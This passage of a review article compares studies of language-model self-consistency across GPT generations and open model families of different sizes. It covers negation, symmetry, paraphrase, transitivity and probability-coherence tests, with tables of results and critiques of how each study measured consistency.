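| Transitivity | WiC | 12.3 / 14.9 | 3.6 / 4.3 |

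GPT-4 had fewer violations in 17 of the 26 comparisons and more in nine. Jang and Lukasiewicz identify improvements in the WiC results on symmetry and transitivity and in one result each on RTE and SNLI. They report no discernible improvement in the other 77% of comparisons.

That is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it seems, because tests of this size can detect only large changes. With the first prompt, for example, negation violations on SNLI fell by about a third, from 13.0% to 8.5%, but with 200 pairs that is only about 1.5 standard errors by the rough formula used for the forecasting results. Jang and Lukasiewicz also give no temperature in their main text, so random variation may account for some of the changed answers.

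The negation results look very different from the forecasting results, where GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5. One reason is that many of the apparent violations on negation are not contradictions. For example, a model that wrongly labels the two pizza sentences as different in meaning should still label them as different after one is negated, but the test counts the repeated answer as a violation.

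Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore also counted only the cases in which the model had judged the original pair correctly. ChatGPT's violation rates then fell to between 1.3% and 7.0%, and GPT-4's were between 0.5% and 9.8%. GPT-4 had a lower rate than ChatGPT in only one of the six comparisons. ChatGPT already handled these short negated sentences well, so GPT-4 had little room to improve.

The symmetry rule is also doubtful for RTE and SNLI, because it assumes that if one sentence does not imply another, the second does not imply the first either. But "a dog is running" implies "an animal is running", and the reverse is not true, so a model that answered both questions correctly would break the rule. On MRPC and WiC, where the order of the sentences should not matter, GPT-4 did better with both prompts.

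The choice of prompt could change which model was more consistent. On RTE, GPT-4 changed its answer after a swap 54.5% of the time with one prompt and 17.0% with the other, while ChatGPT stayed at about 45% with both.

Jang and Lukasiewicz also compared the two chatbots with Electra-large and T5-large, older and much smaller models trained on each task. The older models broke the paraphrase rule 4.5–9.3% of the time, less often than ChatGPT on every task. But they failed about 45% of the WiC transitivity tests, while GPT-4 failed about 4%. A newer and larger model can therefore be much better on one rule and worse on another.

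### Paraphrases from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1

Faghih and colleagues compared the longest series of GPT models on a single test. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini reworded questions from four datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH-500 (harder maths problems).

GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as formal or casual. Faghih and colleagues discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a separate model checked that the two implied each other. These filters left an average of about eight rewordings per question on GSM8K.

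The models answered with greedy decoding, so little of the disagreement should come from random sampling. For the factual questions, a panel of four models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Faghih and colleagues then calculated two measures of disagreement:

- Conflicting sets: the share of questions for which the model's answers to the different wordings received at least two different labels.
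- Mismatch rate: the share of questions for which the answer to the original wording received a different label from the one most common across the rewordings.

A single differing answer makes a set conflict but rarely changes its most common label, so the percentage of conflicting sets is higher than the mismatch rate for all four models. The table gives both, with the mismatch rate in brackets.

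| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 39.83 (21.80) | 33.84 (19.12) | 18.00 (6.93) | 29.71 (13.94) |
| TruthfulQA | 30.79 (16.47) | 28.28 (16.41) | 25.32 (11.14) | 20.99 (9.14) |
| GSM8K | 31.65 (12.70) | 16.44 (2.88) | 15.93 (2.66) | 15.05 (3.09) |
| MATH-500 | 28.28 (17.24) | 11.81 (9.72) | 7.53 (4.11) | 7.69 (4.90) |

GPT-4.1 had fewer conflicting sets than GPT-4o on all four datasets, and GPT-4o had fewer than GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, almost all of the improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 was less than one standard error. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o was barely better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with GPT-4.1.

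The test did not include GPT-4, so the large drop on GSM8K may have happened by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, or later. Only the change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 certainly came after GPT-4. That change is modest, at about two standard errors on each of the factual datasets, and too small to distinguish from chance on the maths ones.

Conflict rates calculated from the paper's appendix are higher than those in its main results. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, combining the separate rates for questions the model first got right and wrong gives about 27%, compared with 15% in the table above. On every dataset, the four models rank in the same order with either set of figures, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage.

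Some of the remaining disagreement comes from flawed paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only rewordings that GPT-5 had also approved, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Flawed paraphrases therefore accounted for a third to a half of these two models' mismatches. The rate for GPT-3.5, the weakest model, hardly changed, at 12.8%.

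GPT-4.1-mini wrote and screened the questions and helped to grade the factual answers, which might also favour it and the larger GPT-4.1. GPT-4 helped to write the forecasting questions, which raised the same concern.

### Why GPT-4.1-mini looks more consistent than GPT-4.1

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini had conflicting labels on 18.00% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 29.71%. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was lower mainly because it was usually wrong. On the original wordings, it answered 79.9% of the questions incorrectly and declined 4.4%, while GPT-4.1 answered 50.0% incorrectly and declined 11.7%.

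All wrong answers to these factual questions get the same label. If the right answer is 1948 and a model answers 1952, 1957 and 1961 to three wordings of the question, the answers count as consistent because all three are wrong, even though they contradict one another. A model that is nearly always wrong is therefore rarely counted as inconsistent.

A rough correction is to ask how often two wordings would get the same label by chance. If a model's labels had nothing to do with the question, the probability would be

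c = p₁² + p₂² + p₃²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers across all the rewordings. This is about 0.66 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.40 for GPT-4.1. Faghih and colleagues report that two randomly chosen wordings actually got the same label about 91% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and 86% for GPT-4.1.

If a is the actual agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, (a − c)/(1 − c) measures how far the model gets from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. By this estimate, GPT-3.5 scores 0.62, GPT-4o 0.70, GPT-4.1-mini 0.74 and GPT-4.1 0.77. GPT-4.1-mini no longer leads, and the scores rise from the oldest model to the newest.

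The models rank in the same order on just the questions that each first got right. After rewording, the most common label was no longer "correct" for 41.5% of these questions with GPT-3.5, 31.9% with GPT-4o, 16.6% with GPT-4.1-mini and 11.3% with GPT-4.1.

Faghih and colleagues also measured how often a model answered every wording of a question correctly, and how often it answered at least one correctly. The next table gives these percentages only for the factual datasets, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the maths datasets.

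| Model | SimpleQA, every wording | SimpleQA, at least one | TruthfulQA, every wording | TruthfulQA, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 29.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.4 | 22.5 | 48.9 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 85.7 |

Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in at least one wording, it answered about half correctly in every wording. The share was 37% for GPT-4.1-mini, 25% for GPT-4o and 14% for GPT-3.5. These figures reflect accuracy as well as consistency, since a more accurate model will also answer more questions correctly in every wording.

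Declined questions also complicate the comparison. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the original SimpleQA questions, far more than GPT-4.1. If a model answers one wording of a question and declines another, its answers count as inconsistent even though it hasn't contradicted itself. Some of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 may therefore come from declining less often.

### GPT-4o and o4-mini on order and family relations

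How consistently reasoning models answer related questions depends on whether they have to remember facts or work them out. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and o4-mini on relations such as "before", "north of" and "mother of".

In one part of the test, the models had to answer using information learned in training. Lin and colleagues asked about every ordered pair in a set, for instance which of two events came first, and drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the arrows run from A to B, B to C and C back to A, the answers cannot all be true.

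They then looked for the order that fitted the most answers and counted the arrows pointing the wrong way. With N items, the inconsistency score is

number of reversed arrows / (N(N − 1)/2)

A set of 20 items has 190 pairs, so eight reversed arrows give a score of 4.2%. The score measures logical consistency rather than accuracy, so an order that is completely wrong but has no loops scores zero. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the method uses an approximation that may slightly overstate the inconsistency.

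| Relations from memory | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, art | 4.2% | 14.7% |
| Dates, ancient | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Dates, recent | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| US cities, east–west / north–south | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 1.1% |
| US states, east–west / north–south | 0.9% / 1.9% | 0.7% / 1.8% |

GPT-4o was more consistent than o4-mini on all three sets of dates, although o4-mini came out almost a year later and OpenAI had trained it to reason at length. The earlier o1-mini was less consistent than both. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference. o4-mini may have memorized fewer dates, and reasoning cannot make up for missing facts.

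In the other part, Lin and colleagues supplied the facts, so each question had one right answer and the score was an ordinary error rate. When the models were given the coordinates of every object on an invented map, neither made a mistake. When they were given only each object's position relative to the previous one, they had to add up long chains of steps. GPT-4o got about 72% of the relations wrong in each direction, while o4-mini got 0% wrong east–west and 3.2% wrong north–south.

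Guessing would produce about 50% errors in each direction, so GPT-4o probably made a systematic mistake, such as reading the directions backwards. The results were less extreme for family relations. Given ten relations among 11 people, the models had to work out all the others. GPT-4o got 13.7% of them wrong, and o4-mini got 2.0% wrong.

### From o4-mini to GPT-5.4 on reworded logic questions

A newer model also did worse than o4-mini on the 350 logic questions that Gu and Chen reworded in April 2026. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model got right in the original wording and the percentage it got right in all five versions. It also shows how often each model got both the original and a particular rewording right.

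| Model | Original | All five versions | Contrapositive | Double negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 scored about ten points below o4-mini on all five versions, a gap of about five standard errors. Both models were almost perfect on the original wording. Release date therefore doesn't reliably predict consistency here, even among one company's models. Gu and Chen ran every model except o4-mini at temperature 0.

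The reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling the model to think step by step before answering raised its score only to 61.7%. Neither change moved GPT-5.4's overall score from 86.6%.

That score did not change because two large effects cancelled out. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 50% to 94% on questions with several negatives, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" But reasoning lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions with words such as "all" and "some".

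The second effect came from excessive caution. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and all 119 answers were wrong. Those 119 questions included 24 of the 50 original wordings.

Gu and Chen count a model as inconsistent even if it answers "cannot be determined" to all five versions of a question. This flaw in their scoring matters more here than it did for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Excluding the questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 85.7% of questions with reasoning off and 97.7% with it on. Longer reasoning seems to have made the model much more consistent on these remaining questions, but also to have kept it from giving answers that it should have been able to give.

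### Tests with only one GPT model

Several studies from 2026 show that recent GPT models still contradict themselves. Each tested a single GPT model, so none can show whether GPT models are improving.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked language models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Answering "Madrid" to both is a contradiction. They took the questions from six existing benchmarks and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means".

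GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of the cases that it had first got right, compared with 60.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate ranged from 31.6% on one set of logic questions to 61.4% on one set of questions about images.

Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, so repeating the original answer to a negated question is a mistake, even though people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" and a model might treat the "not" as a typing error. Among the open models they tested, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. If GPT models behave the same way, greater factual knowledge could make this kind of contradiction more likely.

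*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' moral choices are transitive. GPT-5.2 and four other models read pairs of short scenes, each showing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical safety, and had to choose the worse violation. The test covered all 21 pairs of principles with six sets of scenes, each presented in both orders.

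They read the probability that the model gave to each choice, at temperature 1 and with reasoning off, instead of collecting sampled answers. A set passes if a single ranking of the seven principles agrees with the more probable choice in every pair. GPT-5.2 passed 10 of its 12 sets, the best result of the five models. If coin tosses had decided all 21 choices in a set, about one set in 416 would have passed.

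In six of the 12 sets, GPT-5.2 also gave at least 90% probability to every choice that the ranking required. But when Wasson and colleagues showed the two scenes in the opposite order, the result stayed the same for only three of the six sets of scenes. GPT-5.2's choices usually passed the transitivity check because they formed a coherent ranking, but they often failed on symmetry because the ranking changed depending on which scene came first.

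Averaging can hide this problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged GPT-5.2's probabilities over all 12 sets, they got a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, but none of the individual sets produced that ranking.

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra also changed its answer in 6.7–18.6% of pairs when the order changed, depending on the condition. The model ran at its default temperature, so some of these changes may be random.

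*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Most of the models favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of what the logic required. Changing how a question expressed negation, without changing its meaning, could shift accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

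Hasan and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, who asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities and found them coherent. That study used one fixed prompt, while Hasan and colleagues varied the wording. A model may well give coherent numbers in one format and still change its yes-or-no answers when the wording changes.

### Which results can be compared

Five tests, including the forecasting test, put more than one GPT model through the same questions.

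| Test | GPT models |
|---|---|
| Forecasting questions | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Pairs of sentences | GPT-3.5 (as ChatGPT), GPT-4 |
| Reworded factual and maths questions | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Order and family relations | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o4-mini |
| Reworded logic questions | o4-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 |

None of these tests included both GPT-4 and a later GPT model, so they cannot directly show whether later models are more consistent than GPT-4. GPT-4 changed its answer on 9–11% of MRPC pairs when the two sentences were swapped, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 6.7–18.6% of the pairs in its own test. These figures don't show whether GPT models have improved on symmetry in three years, because the two models had different tasks and one set of pairs may be harder.

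The models that the tests share can't be used to rank the others, because which model is more consistent depends on the task. In a direct comparison, GPT-4o did better on remembered dates and o4-mini on long chains of stated facts. Tests of o4-mini also link GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, but a ranking of those two based on that link would depend on which task provided it.

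## Larger and smaller models of the same family

Developers of open model families often build one generation in much the same way at several known sizes, so comparing these models comes much closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing successive GPT releases. Evidence from these families is mixed. Larger Qwen3 models usually answer reworded questions more consistently, but in a test that uses only the probabilities of single words, larger models break some logical rules more often.

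Models in the same family may differ in more than size. A developer can train the small models on less text, or partly on the outputs of a larger one. Some families also include models from different releases. For example, researchers studying Llama 3 often compare a 1B (one-billion-parameter) model from version 3.2 with an 8B model from version 3.1.

### Qwen3 on reworded questions

Faghih and colleagues gave six Qwen3 models the same reworded questions as the GPT models, once with a long chain of thought and once without. The table shows the mismatch rate, the percentage of questions where rewording changed the model's usual result. The first figure in each cell is without the chain of thought and the second is with it.

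| Size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
| 4B | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| 8B | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

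With reasoning off, the average across the four datasets falls from 18.0% at 0.6B to 9.2% at 14B, and is 9.7% at 32B. Most of the improvement on the maths datasets comes by 4B.

The 32B model has a higher mismatch rate than the 14B model on three of the four datasets. These differences are all within about one standard error, so they don't show that the larger model is worse. On GSM8K, the order reverses if GPT-5.4-mini also has to approve each rewording, with 2.7% for the 32B model and 3.2% for the 14B model. The widest gap is in the share of MATH-500 questions with conflicting results, at 12.3% for 32B and 6.3% for 14B, but these shares represent only 18 and nine questions. The larger model has more than twice as many parameters but isn't clearly more consistent. Accuracy also improved little, rising only on TruthfulQA.

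The mismatch rate treats all wrong answers as the same, so it misses contradictions between different wrong answers. For the maths questions, Faghih and colleagues also calculated how often two randomly chosen wordings got different numbers. On GSM8K with reasoning off, this happened 42% of the time at 0.6B, 15% at 4B, and 11% at both 14B and 32B. Counting only whether answers were right or wrong gives 23% at 0.6B. The smallest model therefore contradicted itself much more often than its mismatch rate suggests, and the larger models' improvement over it was also greater than that rate suggests.

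Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. On MATH-500, the 1.7B model with reasoning had two mismatches in 127 questions, while the 32B model without reasoning had nine in 146. With reasoning on, the mismatch rate did not clearly improve beyond 8B on any dataset.

On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six models. This may be partly because reasoning changed how often they declined to answer. The 14B model declined 25% of the original questions without reasoning and 60% with it, so some mismatches may come from declined questions rather than contradictions, as with GPT-4o. The two settings also don't cover exactly the same questions. For the 32B model, 1,024 questions had usable results without reasoning and 840 with it, probably because Faghih and colleagues accepted a grade only if at least three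 of their four grading models agreed.

The 0.6B model's low mismatch rate of 9.1% on SimpleQA is misleading because the model declined 90% of the original questions and answered none correctly. With reasoning on, it declined only 38%, and its mismatch rate tripled.

GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.4-mini in Gu and Chen's test, which fits the general pattern, though the two models may differ in more than size.

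### Testing logic with next-word probabilities

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 12 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Gemma 3 (Google), Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers read the probabilities of particular next words directly instead of having the models write answers, so random sampling played no part.

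One of their rules is implication. If a golden retriever is a dog, then it is a mammal. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model the words "A golden retriever is a" and read the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" as the next word.
2. Convert each into an estimate of how likely the word is to be an acceptable ending. This is necessary because many words can compete to come next, so even a good ending may have a low probability. The conversion multiplies the word's odds by the approximate number of plausible next words. If there are about 50, a word with a 2% probability ends up at about 50%.
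3. Call the converted probabilities p₁ for "dog" and p₂ for "mammal". The implication fails only if "dog" is acceptable and "mammal" is not. Treating the two as independent, the probability that the implication holds is 1 − p₁(1 − p₂).
4. Compare the result with 0.75, which is what a model would get if both probabilities were 0.5. The model passes if it scores higher.

To estimate the number of plausible words, Richardson and colleagues take the most probable words that together cover 80–95% of the probability. They calculate the entropy H of these words, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them, and use e^H as the estimate.

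A model can score below 0.75 only if it gives "dog" a higher probability than "mammal", which breaks the ordinary rule that a broader statement must be at least as likely as a narrower one. But a model can break this rule and still pass, because it always passes if p₁ is below 0.25, whatever probability it gives "mammal".

The other rules work in a similar way:

- Transitivity has two premises, for instance that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal. The conclusion is that a golden retriever is a mammal, and the score to beat is 7/8.
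- Negation requires "dog" to be acceptable after exactly one of "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a". A model passes if exactly one of the two probabilities is above one half.
- Exclusivity applies the same rule to two categories that cannot both be right, such as "dog" and "reptile".

The facts came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and YAGO, a database of facts about people and places. A GPT model removed unsuitable examples. Two people then checked a sample of the remaining examples, and each judged at least 88% of the sample sound on every rule.

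The table gives the percentage of examples that each model passed.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 69.0 | 65.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.9 | 50.8 | 18.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 45.2 | 19.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7 | 68.7 | 23.1 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.5 | 60.8 | 21.6 | 61.6 |
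| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.2 | 75.3 | 18.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.8 | 73.0 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7 | 69.6 | 20.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4 | 64.1 | 20.9 | 65.9 |

In all three families, the largest model did much worse than the smallest on transitivity and implication. Gemma 3's transitivity score, for example, fell from 81.0% to 40.4%. Each score is based on 307 to 514 examples, so the declines are far too large to be due to chance. They also remained when Richardson and colleagues tried two other ways of converting the probabilities.

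On negation, every model scored between about 16% and 23%, and size made almost no difference. Two random probabilities would pass half the time, so the models were making a systematic error. A model that mostly ignored "not" would behave like this, because it would give "dog" a similar probability in both sentences.

### Why larger models did worse on implication

Richardson and colleagues found that larger models tend to favour the specific premise over the broader conclusion. In Gemma 3, the average converted probability of the premise rose from 0.53 at 270M to 0.70 at 12B, while that of the conclusion fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The changes in Qwen3 were in the same directions but smaller. In Llama 3, the premise hardly changed and the conclusion fell from 0.66 to 0.50.

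For example, when given the cat flea's scientific name in the prompt "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of", the smallest Gemma 3 model gave "flea" a probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78. It scored 1 − 0.07 × 0.22, or about 0.98, and passed easily. The 12B model, unlike the smallest, identified the animal as a flea, giving "flea" 0.83, but it gave "insect" only 0.03, so it scored about 0.19 and failed.

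An example about the arbalest, a kind of crossbow, is even more awkward for the test. The 12B model gave "crossbow" a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.13 for the smallest model, and gave "weapon" 0.55, compared with 0.51. The 12B model thus gave more support to both true statements, but it failed and the smallest model passed. The 12B model did break the rule, since every crossbow is a weapon and "weapon" should have been at least as probable as "crossbow". But the smallest model passed largely because it gave the premise, "crossbow", so little probability.

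Richardson and colleagues also ran a version that requires every true statement in an example to be acceptable, so a model cannot pass by giving a true premise a low probability. In this version, transitivity scores no longer fell from the smallest model to the largest in Gemma 3 (40.8% to 45.1%) or Qwen3 (58.9% to 59.6%), but they still fell in Llama 3 (64.5% to 51.3%). Much of the small models' apparent advantage in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 therefore came from giving true premises low probabilities, which does not explain the decline in Llama 3.

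### Likely wording and likely facts

People may write "a golden retriever is a dog" more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal". A base model learns which words usually come next, so it can give "dog" a higher probability than "mammal" without being any less certain that golden retrievers are mammals. Larger models predict text better, so they may reflect this habit more closely.

The two words also compete for probability. Next-word probabilities must add up to one, so a higher probability for "dog" leaves less for "mammal", even though both are true. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC". Because these words share a limited amount of probability, a correct answer can end up with a lower probability than a wrong one.

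*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that such competition cannot change which option a model ranks first if the words outside the options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. But it can still affect the implication test, because when the premise is well supported, a model has to give both words a high probability to pass.

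The conversion in step 2 doesn't solve this. "Dog" and "mammal" follow the same words, so the conversion multiplies their odds by the same number and cannot change their order. Suppose people complete a sentence about the cat flea with "flea" 90% of the time and "insect" 10% of the time. A model that perfectly predicted what people write would give the words those same probabilities. The estimated number of plausible words would be about 1.4, the converted probabilities would be about 0.93 and 0.13, and the model would fail with a score of 0.20.

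Another study of base models supports this explanation. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how models change their probabilities after new evidence. In one example, the model reads "I prefer reading social observers" and then has to complete "My favourite author is" with an author's name. For two possible answers c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

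log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

The left side is how far the evidence moved the model from one author towards the other. The right side is how far it should have moved the model, according to the model's own probabilities for the evidence. Imran and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two across 6,460 comparisons.

This method largely cancels the effect of familiar wording. If a model prefers "Jane Austen" only because the name is common in text, that preference appears both before and after the evidence, so the subtraction removes it. Measured this way, larger models did better. The correlation rose from 0.66 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.67 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.74 for Qwen2.5 14B. The largest model also did better than the smallest in each of the three other families tested.

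Both studies tested the base models of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The transitivity score fell from 52.7% for the 1B model to 35.2% for the 8B model, while agreement with Bayes' rule improved. Whether the larger model's probabilities were more coherent therefore depended on the rule and on how the researchers measured coherence.

The correlation can also be high even if a model always moves too little. A slope of 1 would mean the models moved by the right amount, but Imran and colleagues report slopes of only 0.30 to 0.48 for the smallest and largest models in each family. Their results also concern a rule other than transitivity, so they cannot prove that common wording caused the failures on transitivity. A better test would be to ask each model whether a golden retriever is a dog and, separately, whether it is a mammal, because "yes" could then be the most probable answer to both questions.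 Until someone does this, the decline is weak evidence that larger models have a poorer grasp of the implication.

Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against reading their results as showing that larger models are worse reasoners overall.

### Consistent by committing to nothing

A model can also avoid contradictions by rarely giving a definite answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested for this with logic problems from the FOLIO collection. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion that may follow from them, contradict them, or do neither.

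They asked each model whether the conclusion followed from the premises and, separately, whether its opposite did. They then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers. If p is the probability of "yes" to the first question and q to the second, they define

commitment = p + q

negation violation = max(0, p + q − 1)

The violation is the commitment minus one, or zero if the commitment is below one. A model that always answers "no" to both questions has no violations, even if its reasoning is poor.

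Unlike the negation check for forecasts, this measure does not penalise totals below one. In a logic problem, "no" to both questions can be correct, because the premises may not determine the answer. But a model can also answer "no" to both questions in almost every problem without being penalised.

| Model | Average commitment | Average violation | Definite answers | Accuracy of definite answers |
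|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 80.0% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.6% |

An answer counts as definite if "yes" to one question has a probability of at least 0.6 and is at least 0.1 more probable than "yes" to the other. Qwen2.5 3B violated the rule far less than TinyLlama, but it gave a definite answer to only about 15 of the 204 problems. It gave no definite answer in 94% of cases where the conclusion did follow, almost as often as in cases where nothing followed (97%). TinyLlama's probability of "yes" averaged about 0.85 across the two questions, and it violated the rule on every problem. Counting "uncertain" as an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 38.2% and 34.3%.

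Mohammad and Hasan describe Qwen2.5 3B as abstaining, but its low probabilities of "yes" mean it usually gave "no" a high probability. It could answer with high probability that neither statement followed and still be wrong. Either way, its low violation is little evidence of how well it reasons.

Comparing model sizes by violations alone can be misleading. Qwen2.5 1.5B had an average violation of 0.166, nearly seven times as high as the 3B model's 0.025, so doubling the size would look like a large improvement. But the smaller model gave definite answers to 30.9% of the problems and had slightly higher overall accuracy, at 40.2%. In Gemma 3, the measure instead favored the smallest model, because it passed many implications by giving true premises little probability.

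The formula used to measure error can create the same problem. Imran and colleagues point out that a model giving every token the same probability would show no error if they measured the squared difference between the two sides of their equation, because evidence would never change the model's probabilities and those probabilities would never imply that they should change. They suspect that a similar bias against confident answers may explain why Fluri and colleagues saw no clear improvement on Bayes' rule from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but they did not test this.

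### Why both size results can hold

The paraphrase study and the next-word study both tested Qwen3. With reasoning off, its mismatch rate on reworded GSM8K questions fell from 17.7% at 0.6B to 3.3% at 14B. In the next-word study, the base models became less consistent over the same range, with their transitivity score falling from 76.4% to 56.4%.

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Faghih and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions and graded their complete answers. Such a model can correctly say that a golden retriever is a dog in one answer and a mammal in another, whereas a base model completing a single sentence has to divide its probability between the two words. The studies also tested different rules. Larger models could become better at recognising that two questions mean the same thing without giving broad categories more probability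 as the next word.

The paraphrase results are more relevant to people who ask a model questions and read its answers. The next-word results matter more to researchers who want to treat a model's token probabilities as its beliefs, since a low probability may only mean that people usually choose another word. Neither study used both methods on the same rule, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from instruction training, the rule, or the measurement method. Asking the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model yes-or-no questions about the same facts would help separate these effects.

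## Random variation and lasting contradictions

A model may give an event a 70% chance and its opposite 50%, then give 62% and 44% when asked again. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120% the first time and 106% the second. Some of the first excess was random variation, which shrinks when runs are averaged. Any excess that remains no matter how many runs are averaged is a lasting contradiction. Averaging runs and lowering the temperature both make answers steadier, but steadier answers can still contradict each other.

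### What averaging can remove

Suppose someone asks a model for the probability of an event and, in a separate session, for the probability of its opposite. Call the forecasts X and Y. Over many runs at one temperature, X averages a, Y averages b, and each has variance s².

The violation is X + Y − 1, which averages a + b − 1. The two forecasts come from separate sessions, so they vary independently and their variances add up to 2s². The expected square of any quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so

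expected squared violation = (a + b − 1)² + 2s²

Averaging n runs of each question divides the variance by n and leaves a and b where they were:

expected squared violation after n runs = (a + b − 1)² + 2s²/n

If a = 0.55, b = 0.60 and s = 0.15, the expected squared violation for a single run is 0.0675. The lasting part is (0.55 + 0.60 − 1)² = 0.0225, and the random part is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. Averaging ten runs reduces the total to 0.027, but the two forecasts still add up to about 115%. No number of runs can bring the total below 0.0225.

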